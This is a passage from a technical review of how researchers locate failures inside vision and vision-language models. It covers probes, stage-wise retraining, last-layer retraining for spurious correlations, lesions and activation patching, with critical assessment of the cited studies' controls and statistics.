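The researchers did the adding, so that total does not show that the model had a representation of the quantity. Pang and colleagues got better evidence by training the model to say whether a board and a string of text contained the same number of stones and letters, again with no more than 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So it had some representation of quantities that it could not name, though 70% accuracy does not require an exact one. When asked for the number, it tended to answer 49, 5 or 6, or nothing, instead of a number close to the correct one.

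Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 stones. The model's accuracy declined beyond about five stones and approached zero by 15. The total from the probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probes on the first 40 layers of the language model were over 99% accurate. Pang and colleagues conclude that this model also fails at naming the quantity. But their evidence comes from probes and the pattern of errors, not the comparison test, so the model may instead have failed to add up the stones.

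### Diagrams

The studies of grids, charts and counting all found the missing information in the encoder. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, had less success with diagrams. Each image contained five lettered shapes, called nodes, with arrows between some of them. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 95.5% of the time about a node's colour and 81.2% of the time about whether an arrow connected two nodes. It was near chance on the arrow's direction (53.9%) and on whether one node could be reached from another in two steps (55.9%).

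Linear probes on the encoder recovered facts about single nodes well, with higher accuracy in deeper layers, but their accuracy on facts about arrows stayed close to chance throughout. This looks like an encoder failure, or at least a task that is done later, in the language model. In the language model, probe accuracy on most facts rose sharply at the question words that name the nodes, which suggests that the model assembles some of these facts there. Accuracy on two-step paths was only slightly above chance.

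Yoshida and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the signals for direction and paths are present, because they count a fact as decodable wherever a probe beats chance. A probe can do that by luck, especially when the score for a layer comes from its best position. Each layout of nodes had 200 test images for a two-option question, so the accuracy of random guessing between the two options has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 100 such probes would average about 59% if their errors were independent. The real effect of luck is smaller, because neighbouring positions are not independent and the probes could also predict that the target was absent. Even so, a score a few points above 50% is not good evidence that the encoder records which way an arrow points.

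### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from the probes. The chart probes read every patch of the image together, while the diagram probes read one vector at a time. To determine that an arrow runs from A to B, the model has to combine two labels and an arrowhead, which usually lie in different patches. The encoder could record all three perfectly without any one vector containing the answer, in which case a probe on the whole encoder output might still find it.

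The studies also disagree about the connector. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the failures in their three models to the handoff. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, Yoshida and colleagues found nearly the same probe accuracy at the start of the language model as at the end of the encoder. The grid study also tested this model, but its probes covered only the encoder, so the fault could be in either the connector or the language model. The diagram result makes the connector a less likely cause, though the colours of a dense grid are finer detail than the colour of one node.

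Language-side failures also occur with natural images. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs' encoders capture information about depth and about which points match between images, but the VLMs often fail to use it. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yifan Li and colleagues in which linear probes were much better than the model's own answers at judging whether an object was present in a photograph. Most of that gap arose at the output head, which converts the language model's last vector into words.

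### Pixels and untrained encoders

The most basic objection to probing is that the raw pixels also contain the answer. On a 32-by-32 grid, each cell fills exactly one patch, so a classifier could score 100% from each patch's average colour. Each Go stone was also the size of a patch. A perfect score on such images shows that the encoder preserved the information, but it doesn't show that the encoder computed anything new.

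A researcher who only wants to show that information was lost after the encoder can ignore how easy that information was to preserve. But recoverability alone is weak evidence that the encoder recognises shapes or counts objects, because a working stage can't add information about the image (the data processing inequality) and can only make the existing information more usable.

A probe's accuracy at a given stage can be compared with two baselines. One is the same probe trained on the pixels. The other is the same probe trained on an encoder with the same design but random weights, because the design alone may carry colours and positions forward. If the probe on the trained stage beats both, training has made the information easier to read out.

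Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues report these baselines, but Zhang and colleagues compared the encoders before and after training as part of a VLM. At 32 by 32, the probe scored 75.4% on the encoder that Qwen3-VL-8B started from and 100% on the final one. A simple method using the pixels would also have reached 100%, so an encoder can make even plain colours harder to read. Training on image-and-text tasks reversed this effect.

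The diagram study has something close to a pixel baseline, because the lowest layer of the encoder contains only a simple recoding of each patch's pixels. Probe accuracy for facts about nodes rose in higher layers. Probes could also read the number of arrows from patches of plain white background, so the encoder must have brought that information in from elsewhere in the image. Finding the arrow count there is much better evidence of processing than finding a black stone in the vector for the patch that contains it.

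### Probes that compute the answer

A powerful probe may perform the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the model. If a stage encodes the orientations of two lines as a and b, each +1 or −1, no linear probe can determine whether the lines match, but a probe with two hidden units can. One unit computes a + b and the other −a − b, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The sum of their outputs is 2 when the lines match and 0 when they differ, so the probe would score 100% even on a stage that had never compared the lines.

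For this reason researchers often use only linear probes, or train probes of several sizes and report the smallest that succeeds. Zhang and colleagues describe their probe as equivalent to a linear classifier, but it has a hidden layer of 512 units. The hidden layer hardly matters for reading colours, but it would matter a great deal for judging whether two lines are parallel.

A linear probe can also be very large. LLaMA-3.2's encoder produces 1,601 vectors of 1,280 numbers, so a chart probe has about two million inputs. With 16 outputs it has nearly 33 million weights, and Tartaglini and colleagues trained it on 1,200 images. A probe of this size could fit almost any set of labels to its training images, so only its accuracy on held-out images is informative.

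Shuffling the labels tests how much the probe can achieve on its own. If the researcher assigns the training labels to images at random, accuracy on held-out images should fall to chance. If it does not, something has leaked between the two sets, such as near-identical images. A stricter version replaces the real labels with an arbitrary but consistent code, such as a random letter for each position on a scatter plot. If the probe learns the letters as easily as the coordinates, it is powerful enough to build its own lookup table, and its success with the coordinates is weaker evidence of how the model represents them.

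Probes can also learn shortcuts. In a pilot, some of Yoshida and colleagues' probes reached 100% accuracy on the colour of node A by reporting the colour of whatever node was in the patch, without identifying it as A. They added training images without the target, for which the correct answer was "absent". The probe then had to detect whether the target was there before reporting its colour.

### Transfer to new conditions

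A probe that has only memorised its training images should fail when the conditions change. The chart probes worked on new combinations of coordinates, and the counting probe worked on boards with more than twice as many stones as it had trained on. The larger boards were a limited test, because each patch still contained one stone or none, so the extra stones did not make any single patch much harder to classify.

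For line drawings, the most informative probe test is to train the probe on photographs and test it on drawings. If the probe succeeds, the stage represents the objects similarly in both, and the model's own readout, which was also trained on photographs, receives the information in a form it can use. If the probe succeeds only after training on drawings, the information is present, but perhaps in a form the readout never learned to use.

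A probe can also fail to transfer because of which units it relies on. In the toy network of mugs and kettles, a probe trained on photographs might rely on the surface unit and fail on drawings, even though the outline unit still separates drawn mugs from drawn kettles.

### Equal training for the model

Part of the gap between a probe's performance and the model's may reflect training, because usually only the probe is trained on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on 8,000 images, which for a 32-by-32 grid supplied about 8.2 million labelled cells. The VLM got one set of instructions and no examples.

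The best check comes from Tartaglini and colleagues, who trained each VLM on up to 100,000 examples from nine chart tasks, one of which was reporting positions. These are the percentages of positions reported correctly after training on the larger set.

| | Own answer before training | Own answer after training | Probe on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 63.9 | 91.7 | 100 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 41.9 | 88.0 | 100 |
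| InternVL3 | 91.5 | 99.2 | 100 |

Training closed between 77% and 91% of the gap, so most of it did not come from a permanent barrier between the encoder and the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues emphasise that the trained models still fell short of perfect scores across all nine tasks, which they take as a sign of limits in the architecture. But the models reached 98% to 99% on their training examples, so some of the shortfall is a failure to generalise, which more varied data might reduce.

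This control shows that comparing a trained probe with an untrained model exaggerates how badly the model is built for the task. It doesn't locate the original fault, because the training changed every part of the model, including the encoder.

Tartaglini and colleagues point out that even a probe that passes all these checks may rely on features the model doesn't use. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and observe the effect on the model's answers.

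### When a probe fails

Probes are less reliable as evidence that information is missing. As Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge, the information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread over several positions.

The 64-by-64 grids show how a probe's own design can limit its score. Each patch now contains four cells. The resizing step gives each cell a blend of its own patch's vector and those of neighbouring patches, and the same small network classifies every cell. The network therefore has little information to distinguish a patch's top left cell from its bottom right one, even if the encoder recorded both.

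Suppose a probe could recover the four colours in a patch perfectly but not their places. Its best strategy would be to give the most common colour for all four cells. There are 81 ways to colour four cells with three colours. In 3 of them the most common colour fills all four cells, in 24 it fills three, and in the other 54 it fills two. The probe would on average get

(3 × 4 + 24 × 3 + 54 × 2) ÷ 81 = 2.37

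of the four cells right, or 59%. The actual probe scored 54.8% on Qwen's encoder and 69.3% on InternVL's. Zhang and colleagues treat the errors at this size as blind spots in the encoders, but a score in this range could come largely from the probe.

The 48-by-48 grids are better evidence of a weakness in an encoder. On these grids, a probe of the same design scored 98.8% on InternVL's encoder and 72.3% on Qwen's. InternVL's result shows that the design can score high, so Qwen's encoder must hold the colours in a less accessible form, if it still holds them all. The smaller encoder in the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL scored 81.6%, so the larger encoder's low score is not due to size alone.

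A researcher can make a stronger case that a stage lacks some information by using probes that read several patches together and probes with a hidden layer. The same probes should also succeed somewhere, ideally at an earlier stage of the same model. If they can read an arrow's direction from one layer but all fail at the next, the model has probably lost that information between the two layers. If they fail at every layer, including the first, the probes may be too weak, because the arrow's direction is in the pixels.

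## Retraining one stage at a time

Instead of attaching a probe to a stage, a researcher can freeze the model's early stages, retrain the later ones on drawings, and test the network on new drawings. If the network now names them correctly, the frozen stages must already have supplied enough information for the task, since they did not change. They are intact in that sense, although the original network may not have used the information.

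The reverse experiment freezes the later stages and retrains the early ones. If the model then performs well, this suggests that the later stages can still work when they receive suitable input.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches

*From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on photographs from ImageNet. It has five blocks of convolutional layers, each ending in a pooling layer, and three fully connected layers after the last block. The test images showed 42 objects in three versions: a photograph without its background, a line drawing that closely followed the photograph's contours, and a sketch with less detail and distorted contours. The table gives the percentage of images named correctly.

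| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs | 79 | 14 | 2 |
| VGG-16 trained on stylised images | 79 | 50 | 14 |
| VGG-16 with later layers retrained on drawings | 86 | 79 | 21 |

Retraining raised the score on drawings from 6 of 42 to 33 of 42, which equaled the original network's score on photographs. Singer and colleagues chose which layers to retrain by comparing the network's representations of photographs and drawings.

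### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of representations by comparing the distances within each set. At a given layer, Singer and colleagues computed the distance between each pair of photographs as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two activity patterns. The 42 objects give 861 pairs. They did the same for the drawings, then measured how well the two lists of distances agreed in rank order.

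Suppose the distances between photographs are 0.2 for mug and jug, 0.7 for jug and kettle, and 0.9 for mug and kettle. If the corresponding distances between drawings are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the order is the same, so the similarity score is 1. The method never compares a photograph directly with a drawing, so the score can be high even if the drawings produce quite different activity from the photographs.

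In VGG-16, the similarity between photographs and drawings rose up to the fourth pooling layer and then fell sharply, while the similarity between drawings and sketches stayed high. Singer and colleagues concluded that the network processes photographs and drawings similarly up to that layer, and that later layers are biased towards photographs.

A control with random weights weakens the first half of that conclusion. In an untrained VGG-16, the similarity between photographs and drawings also increased up to the fourth pooling layer, and kept increasing after it. At that layer, the trained network's score was not significantly higher than the untrained one's. A high score is poor evidence of useful features, because an untrained network that cannot recognize anything can also achieve it. The drop in similarity in later layers is more informative, since it appeared only after training.

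Singer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell manmade objects from natural ones. It succeeded on drawings from the fourth pooling layer onward, so the later layers still held some information about the drawn objects. But a classifier trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings at any layer, including the one where similarity peaked. The information may take a different form for drawings, although a test with 42 objects could easily miss modest transfer.

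### Texture bias

Texture bias, the tendency to classify objects by their surface texture rather than their shape, could explain the late divergence. To test this, Singer and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the training set in which an algorithm changed each photograph's texture but largely preserved its shapes. This network named half the drawings correctly and did as well as the original on photographs. The similarity between photographs and drawings also fell less in its later layers than in the original's.

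This is good evidence that texture bias contributed to the failure, but it does not show which layers caused the bias, because the training shaped every layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, came closer to separating the layers' effects. They tested ResNet-50 on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. A network trained on photographs classified them by shape 21.4% of the time, and one trained entirely on stylised images did so 81.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer of the first network on stylised images raised its rate to 34.0%. The last layer alone can therefore account for about a fifth of the 60-point difference, at least with this method of retraining.

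### What the result shows about each layer

Singer and colleagues froze the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16 (conv1-1 to conv4-3) and retrained the last three convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings covering the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each layer in VGG-16 receives input only from the layer before it, so if the output of conv4-3 is sufficient for naming these drawings, the output of every earlier layer is too.

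The experiment doesn't show which of the six retrained layers needed to change. Retraining only the last layer might have been enough, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't test retraining only the early layers, so we don't know whether an early repair would have worked equally well.

With 42 images, a score of 79% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the retrained network could still be noticeably worse on drawings than on photographs. It also named 66% of 2,000 other drawings correctly, choosing from 1,000 categories, which is better evidence of a real recovery. These drawings also helped to select the training settings, so the 66% may be slightly high.

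For sketches, the result does not show that the early layers are intact. Singer and colleagues point out that ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings, so the later layers may have had too little training on rough ones. Alternatively, recognising a rough sketch may require a way of grouping parts into a whole that VGG-16 lacks. Retraining on rough sketches would help to separate these explanations only if it succeeded, because another failure would be compatible with both.

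### Surgical fine-tuning

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the results of retraining different parts of a network. They used surgical fine-tuning, which trains one group of neighbouring layers further while freezing all the others. They distinguished three kinds of change between the original and the new data. An input-level shift alters the pixels, for instance by adding noise. A feature-level shift keeps the categories but changes what belongs to them, such as which vegetables appear under "vegetable". An output-level shift changes how the features relate to the labels.

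The table gives one example of each, with the percentage of new images classified correctly.

| Shift | Best part to retrain | Before | After retraining that part | After retraining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: CIFAR-10-C, corrupted images | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Feature: Entity-30, new subtypes | A middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Output: CIFAR-Flip, reversed labels | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |

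In CIFAR-Flip, the fault is known to be in the last layer. The images are unchanged, but the labels are reversed, so 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on. The earlier layers therefore work as before, and the last layer only has to reassign its outputs. A method that located the fault in any other layer would be unreliable, but retraining one stage at a time correctly locates it in the last.

A small network shows why the right layer can matter. Let its output be

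f(x) = v · φ(Bx),

where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the new images are x′ = Ax, where A is a change that can be undone. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not help. If A reverses the sign of every input and all the values in Bx were positive, they are now all negative, and φ turns them into zeros. Every image then looks the same to the last layer.

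Now suppose the images stay the same but the correct outputs change sign. Replacing v with −v solves the problem. If the values in v are all positive, changing B cannot solve it, because φ never outputs a negative value and so the model's output cannot be negative.

Line drawings are hard to place in this scheme. They differ from photographs in their pixels, which suggests an input-level shift and a repair in the first block. But a drawing omits the object's surface, and no first layer can restore it, so the proof for reversible changes does not apply. Singer and colleagues showed that a late repair can work for drawings. Finding the best place for the repair would require repeating Lee and colleagues' full comparison with drawings.

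### Retraining only the last layer

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network can do well by using the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on such data, then trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a similar test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, the lowest group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

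This fault resembles that of the toy network that named mugs and kettles by their surfaces. The bird's features were available, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Even when every waterbird in training appeared over water, the network could identify birds against plain grey, with 94% accuracy on the kind it recognised less well. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the bird features there.

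Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to the method in networks trained from scratch. Their images had a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle accurately. It could recover simpler objects, such as a coat or a dress, shown in place of the vehicle. A network can therefore fail to learn a feature properly when an easier one always predicts the answer.

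Accuracy can also recover while the model still relies on features that respond to the wrong thing. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, coloured patches appeared beside many benign lesions but never beside malignant ones. After retraining, the last layer still relied on some units that responded to a lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present.

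Le and colleagues also report that, for lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on malignant ones but fell from 94% to 78% on benign ones. The average of the two rose by only about 2.5 points. Most of the apparent repair may therefore have come from the model answering "malignant" more often. A tester who looked only at the worst group would have missed this.

### Transformers and newer encoders

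Later work confirms that an early or middle layer can be a better starting point for a repair than the last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on different layers of frozen networks, with plenty of images from the new conditions. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the usual last-layer method by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four datasets. So if a new last layer fails to repair a network, the features it needs may still exist in an earlier layer. In vision transformers, the differences were much smaller, from −0.2 to +1.3 points on three datasets.

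Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found a pattern in a vision transformer that resembles the late divergence in VGG-16. They trained a linear probe on each layer for 11 sets of images. As the images became less like the training data, results from the last layers worsened more than those from the middle layers. After they retrained the whole transformer on a given set, the last layers again gave the best results.

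This late weakness depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of frozen encoders. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the final layer's output, which is the standard location, and the gain from using the best location anywhere in the encoder. The Sketch dataset contains sketches, and Quickdraw contains quick, simple drawings.

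| Encoder | Sketch, final output | Gain from best location | Quickdraw, final output | Gain from best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.1 | +7.3 | 43.5 | +4.1 |
| DINOv2 | 73.9 | +2.8 | 59.6 | +8.4 |
| DINOv3 | 77.4 | +1.4 | 61.0 | +7.0 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | +1.0 | 60.7 | +6.9 |

The ViT learned from labelled photographs, much as VGG-16 did. The three other encoders did far better on Sketch, and on that dataset a probe inside their final layer did as well as one anywhere else. So not all vision models share VGG-16's late fault. Larger and more varied training sets may explain the difference, in which case sketches may not be out of distribution for these encoders. On Quickdraw, however, middle layers still beat the final one. The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best of many probe locations by test score.

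These results concern encoders without a language model, and Tartaglini and colleagues retrained whole VLMs. To locate a fault, a researcher could instead retrain only the encoder, only the connector or only the language model, starting from the same VLM each time. Suppose a VLM fails to compare line lengths but succeeds on new lines after only its language model is retrained on the task. The encoder and connector must then have passed on enough information about length.

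### A repair in the wrong place

A retrained stage can compensate for a fault in another. Suppose somebody reverses the last layer of the toy network, so that it answers "kettle" when the surface unit is positive and "mug" when it is negative. Retraining the previous stage could reverse the sign of the surface unit. Every photograph would then get the right name, even though the last layer is still reversed.

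Lee and colleagues tested how often this happens by adding noise to the weights of one part of a network and then retraining each part in turn. The network had three blocks and a last layer. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
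| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

Retraining the damaged block was clearly best in the first three columns. When the damage was in the last layer, retraining block 3 worked just as well as retraining that layer. A researcher who tried only block 3 would therefore have blamed the wrong part, though trying every part would at least have revealed the tie.

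The experiment is encouraging, but its faults were unusually simple because each was confined to one part of a network that had previously worked. A network trained on photographs may have several stages that handle drawings poorly, and those stages may never have handled drawings well.

Lee and colleagues also found a clue that takes less computation, since it needs only one training run. During training, each weight has a gradient, which measures how changing that weight would affect the error. They divided the size of a layer's gradients by the size of its weights, and the ratio was consistently larger in the damaged part. This ratio can be used to check the comparison of final accuracies.

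### Data, optimisers and chance

The best part to retrain can also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Lee and colleagues tested two standard optimisers, SGD and AdamW, with a vision transformer on two sets of images. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples, which differ between hospitals in lighting, among other things. FMoW contains satellite photographs, and the new images came from Africa. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three runs.

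| Part retrained | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 | 96.2 | 41.7 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 (0.4) | 36.0 (0.1) | 96.9 (0.1) | 41.8 (0.1) |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 (4.1) | 44.9 (2.6) | 96.6 (0.1) | 46.1 (2.3) |
| Everything | 92.3 (1.7) | 38.9 (0.5) | 96.4 (0.4) | 29.2 (2.6) |

With SGD, retraining the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, added 9.4 points on Camelyon17 and 0.5 on FMoW. Retraining the last three blocks added 1.3 points on Camelyon17 and 9.4 on FMoW. As with crossed patterns in patients, a single resource cannot explain these results, so the explanation can't just be that one part of the network is easier to retrain than the other.

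With only three runs, a standard test that allows for unequal variation requires the difference between the two repairs to be about 4.3 times its standard error for significance at the 5% level. The difference is 5.9 times its standard error on FMoW, which is significant. On Camelyon17 it is only 3.4 times, which is not significant, because results for the last three blocks varied so much.

With AdamW, the crossing nearly disappears. The network already scored 96.2% on Camelyon17, so there was little left to repair, and the two methods differed by only 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues had also used AdamW in the original training, so part of the fault found in the SGD experiment may have come from how the first network was trained.

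The last column also shows why a failed repair is weak evidence. Retraining the whole network on FMoW lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while retraining only the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. Retraining the whole network could have produced those same changes, so a better solution was available that training did not reach.

A shortage of data makes such failures more likely. The FMoW experiment used 62 images for retraining, one per category. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of freezing layers to limited data, and on corrupted images the gap between retraining the first block and retraining everything narrowed as they added data. A researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with different amounts of data and more than one optimiser, because if the best stage to retrain changes, the experiment has not located a fault.

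### Uncovering an ability or creating one

The most serious objection is that retraining may teach the network something new. The layers that Singer and colleagues retrained hold about 94% of VGG-16's weights, and the 51,000 drawings used for retraining covered the same categories as the test. The later layers might therefore have learned to recognise drawings largely afresh, using early features that were only moderately useful.

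*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) cites a proof that adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale activity, lets a network with random weights reproduce any network smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the width. In this extreme case, the retrained network can perform the task even though its frozen weights contain no knowledge of it.

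This objection affects the stronger claim that training on photographs had given the frozen layers features suited to drawings, but not the claim that those layers passed on enough information. The direct control is to give the early layers random weights, freeze them, and retrain the later layers on the same drawings. If this network does as well as the original, the early layers' training on photographs does not explain the recovery. Singer and colleagues used a random network in their similarity analysis but did not report retraining one.

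One result counts against wholesale relearning. After the later layers were trained only on drawings, the network named 36 of the 42 photographs, up from 33. If those layers had learned a new method suited only to drawings, the network would probably have named far fewer photographs.

The number of drawings needed for retraining is also informative. If a handful per category restores most of the accuracy, the repair probably relies on features that were already useful. If accuracy rises slowly over tens of thousands of drawings, learning from scratch becomes a more likely explanation. Training an untrained copy of the whole network on the same drawings would show how much accuracy is possible from the drawings alone.

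The strictest control is to retrain the later layers on drawings of half the categories and test them on drawings of the other half. Photographs of all the categories should remain in the training set, or the network may stop predicting the categories left out of the drawings. If the network then correctly names drawn kettles without having been trained on any, it cannot have memorised what a drawn kettle looks like, so it must have connected the drawing with what it had learned about kettles from photographs.

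## Disabling or replacing activity inside the network

To test whether the original network uses a stage's information, a researcher changes the activity inside the network while it processes an image and checks whether its answer changes. Probes and retraining cannot show whether the original network uses that information.

### Lesioning selected units

A lesion is the deliberate disabling of units or connections. With units, the procedure is as follows.

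1. Choose a set of units, for example those that respond more to faces than to anything else.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on each task, using images that played no part in the choice.
3. Set the chosen units' activity to zero and measure accuracy again, without retraining anything.
4. Do the same with random sets of units of equal size from the same layers.
5. Compare the losses on each task.

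If disabling the chosen units impairs one task much more than the other, and disabling random sets of units does not, the network relies on the chosen units mainly for the more impaired task. The random sets are needed because losing any units might hurt the harder task more.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, disabled filters in a network trained both to recognise faces and to categorise objects. Disabling the filters that mattered most for one task harmed that task more than the other. The design did not reserve filters for either task, so the division arose during training.

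That network was trained with labels for both tasks. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found a similar division in a network trained without labels. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Using a method from brain imaging, they then showed it faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and picked out the units in each layer that responded significantly more to one of the first four. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network, whose selectivity did not carry over to new pictures.

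To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a linear readout on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The right category was among its top five guesses 61.5% of the time. They then silenced all the units selective for one domain, such as faces or scenes, in every layer. For the ten categories most affected by silencing the face units, accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When they silenced the scene units, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points. They used separate images to pick the ten categories and to measure the loss, so the selection did not inflate the result. Across all 1,000 categories, the losses from silencing the units of two different domains had an average correlation of 0.02. Silencing random sets of units of equal size did not produce meaningful differences between categories.

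The names of the units are a poor guide to what the network uses them for. Disabling the face units most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts. Disabling the word units impaired the recognition of insects. A better predictor of the change in accuracy was how strongly a category activated the units before the lesion (average correlation −0.57).

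The main lesion removed units from every layer, so it isolates a route through the network rather than a single stage. But when Prince and colleagues silenced the face units in just one late layer, the relationship between activation and loss was about as strong. It also held when they chose the units by a different rule.

### When the choice of units changes the result

Researchers can also choose units by their connections. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, linked the units of image classifiers by the strength of their connections or by how closely their activity was correlated, then used an algorithm to divide them into clusters. They disabled the part of each cluster that lay in a given layer and compared the loss with that from disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. The clusters were disproportionately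 likely to be important, but they were not always more important than random groups on average.

An unusually large share of clusters can matter more than random groups of units even when the average cluster does not. Suppose each of ten clusters is compared with 19 random groups, and lesioning a random group lowers accuracy by 4 points on average. Lesioning three of the clusters lowers accuracy by 10 points each, more than lesioning any of their random groups, while lesioning the other seven lowers it by 1 point each. By chance, only one cluster in 20 should exceed all 19 of its random groups, so three out of ten is far more than expected. Yet the average drop for the ten clusters is 3.7 points, slightly less than for random groups. A researcher can therefore use a diagram of tightly connected units to choose which groups to test, but still has to lesion each one to find out whether it matters.

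Another way to choose units is by their resemblance to a part of the brain. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that this can go badly wrong. They fitted two weighted sums of the units in one AlexNet layer to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The first sum allowed positive and negative weights and tended to spread them over many units, while the second allowed only positive weights and favoured few units. Both predicted the region's responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

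They then lesioned the 1% of units with the largest weights under each mapping, about 41 of 4,096, and measured the loss of accuracy in each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Several of the categories that lost the most accuracy under the positive mapping contained faces, such as "trombone", whose pictures often include the player. Under the other mapping, the categories with the largest losses included "container ship" and "pole".

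Two formulas can predict a brain region's response equally well but use very different units. Suppose every test image shows either a face or a ship, and the region responds with 1 to faces and 0 to ships. Unit F is 1 for faces and 0 for ships, and unit S is the reverse. Then F and 1 − S both predict the region perfectly, but lesioning F would harm face recognition and lesioning S would harm ship recognition. Requiring positive weights rules out 1 − S.

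The example covers one layer and one brain region in one person, so 0.149 may not be typical. The lesions were all made in AlexNet, so they don't show which mapping is right about the brain. They do show that two sets of units can match the same data equally well but have quite different roles in the network. The same caution applies to Singer and colleagues' similarity scores for photographs and drawings, which compare patterns of activity without testing what the later layers do with them.

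### Activation patching

Whereas a lesion removes activity, activation patching takes activity from an image the model handles (the donor) and inserts it while the model processes an image it fails on (the receiver).

1. Run the model on the donor and save its activity at every layer.
2. Run it on the receiver and record the wrong answer.
3. Run it on the receiver again, but replace the activity of some units or positions at one layer with the saved activity, and let the later layers continue from there.
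4. Check whether the answer is now right.
5. Repeat with other layers and positions.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that this method requires a full extra run for every layer and position tested. With 32 layers and 600 positions, that would be 19,200 runs for one pair of images.

Researchers often measure a change in the model's preference as well as in its answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the difference d between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect answer. The recovered fraction is

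(d after patching − d on the receiver) ÷ (d on the donor − d on the receiver).

If d is 4 on the donor, −2 on the receiver and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the difference (3 ÷ 6), which is enough to make the answer correct.

The choice of donor determines what recovery shows. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* uses the same image for donor and receiver, but adds enough noise to the receiver's image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance. Recovery then shows where information about the image in general passes through. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead edits one object, attribute or relation in the image, so recovery shows where information about that one fact passes through. For the network that fails on drawings, a natural pair would be a photograph and a drawing of the same kettle.

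Researchers learn very little from replacing all the activity at one layer. If the replacement covers a complete cut through the network, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so they must give the donor's answer. This is true at every depth, wherever the fault lies. A patch is informative only if it replaces only part of the activity that crosses the cut.

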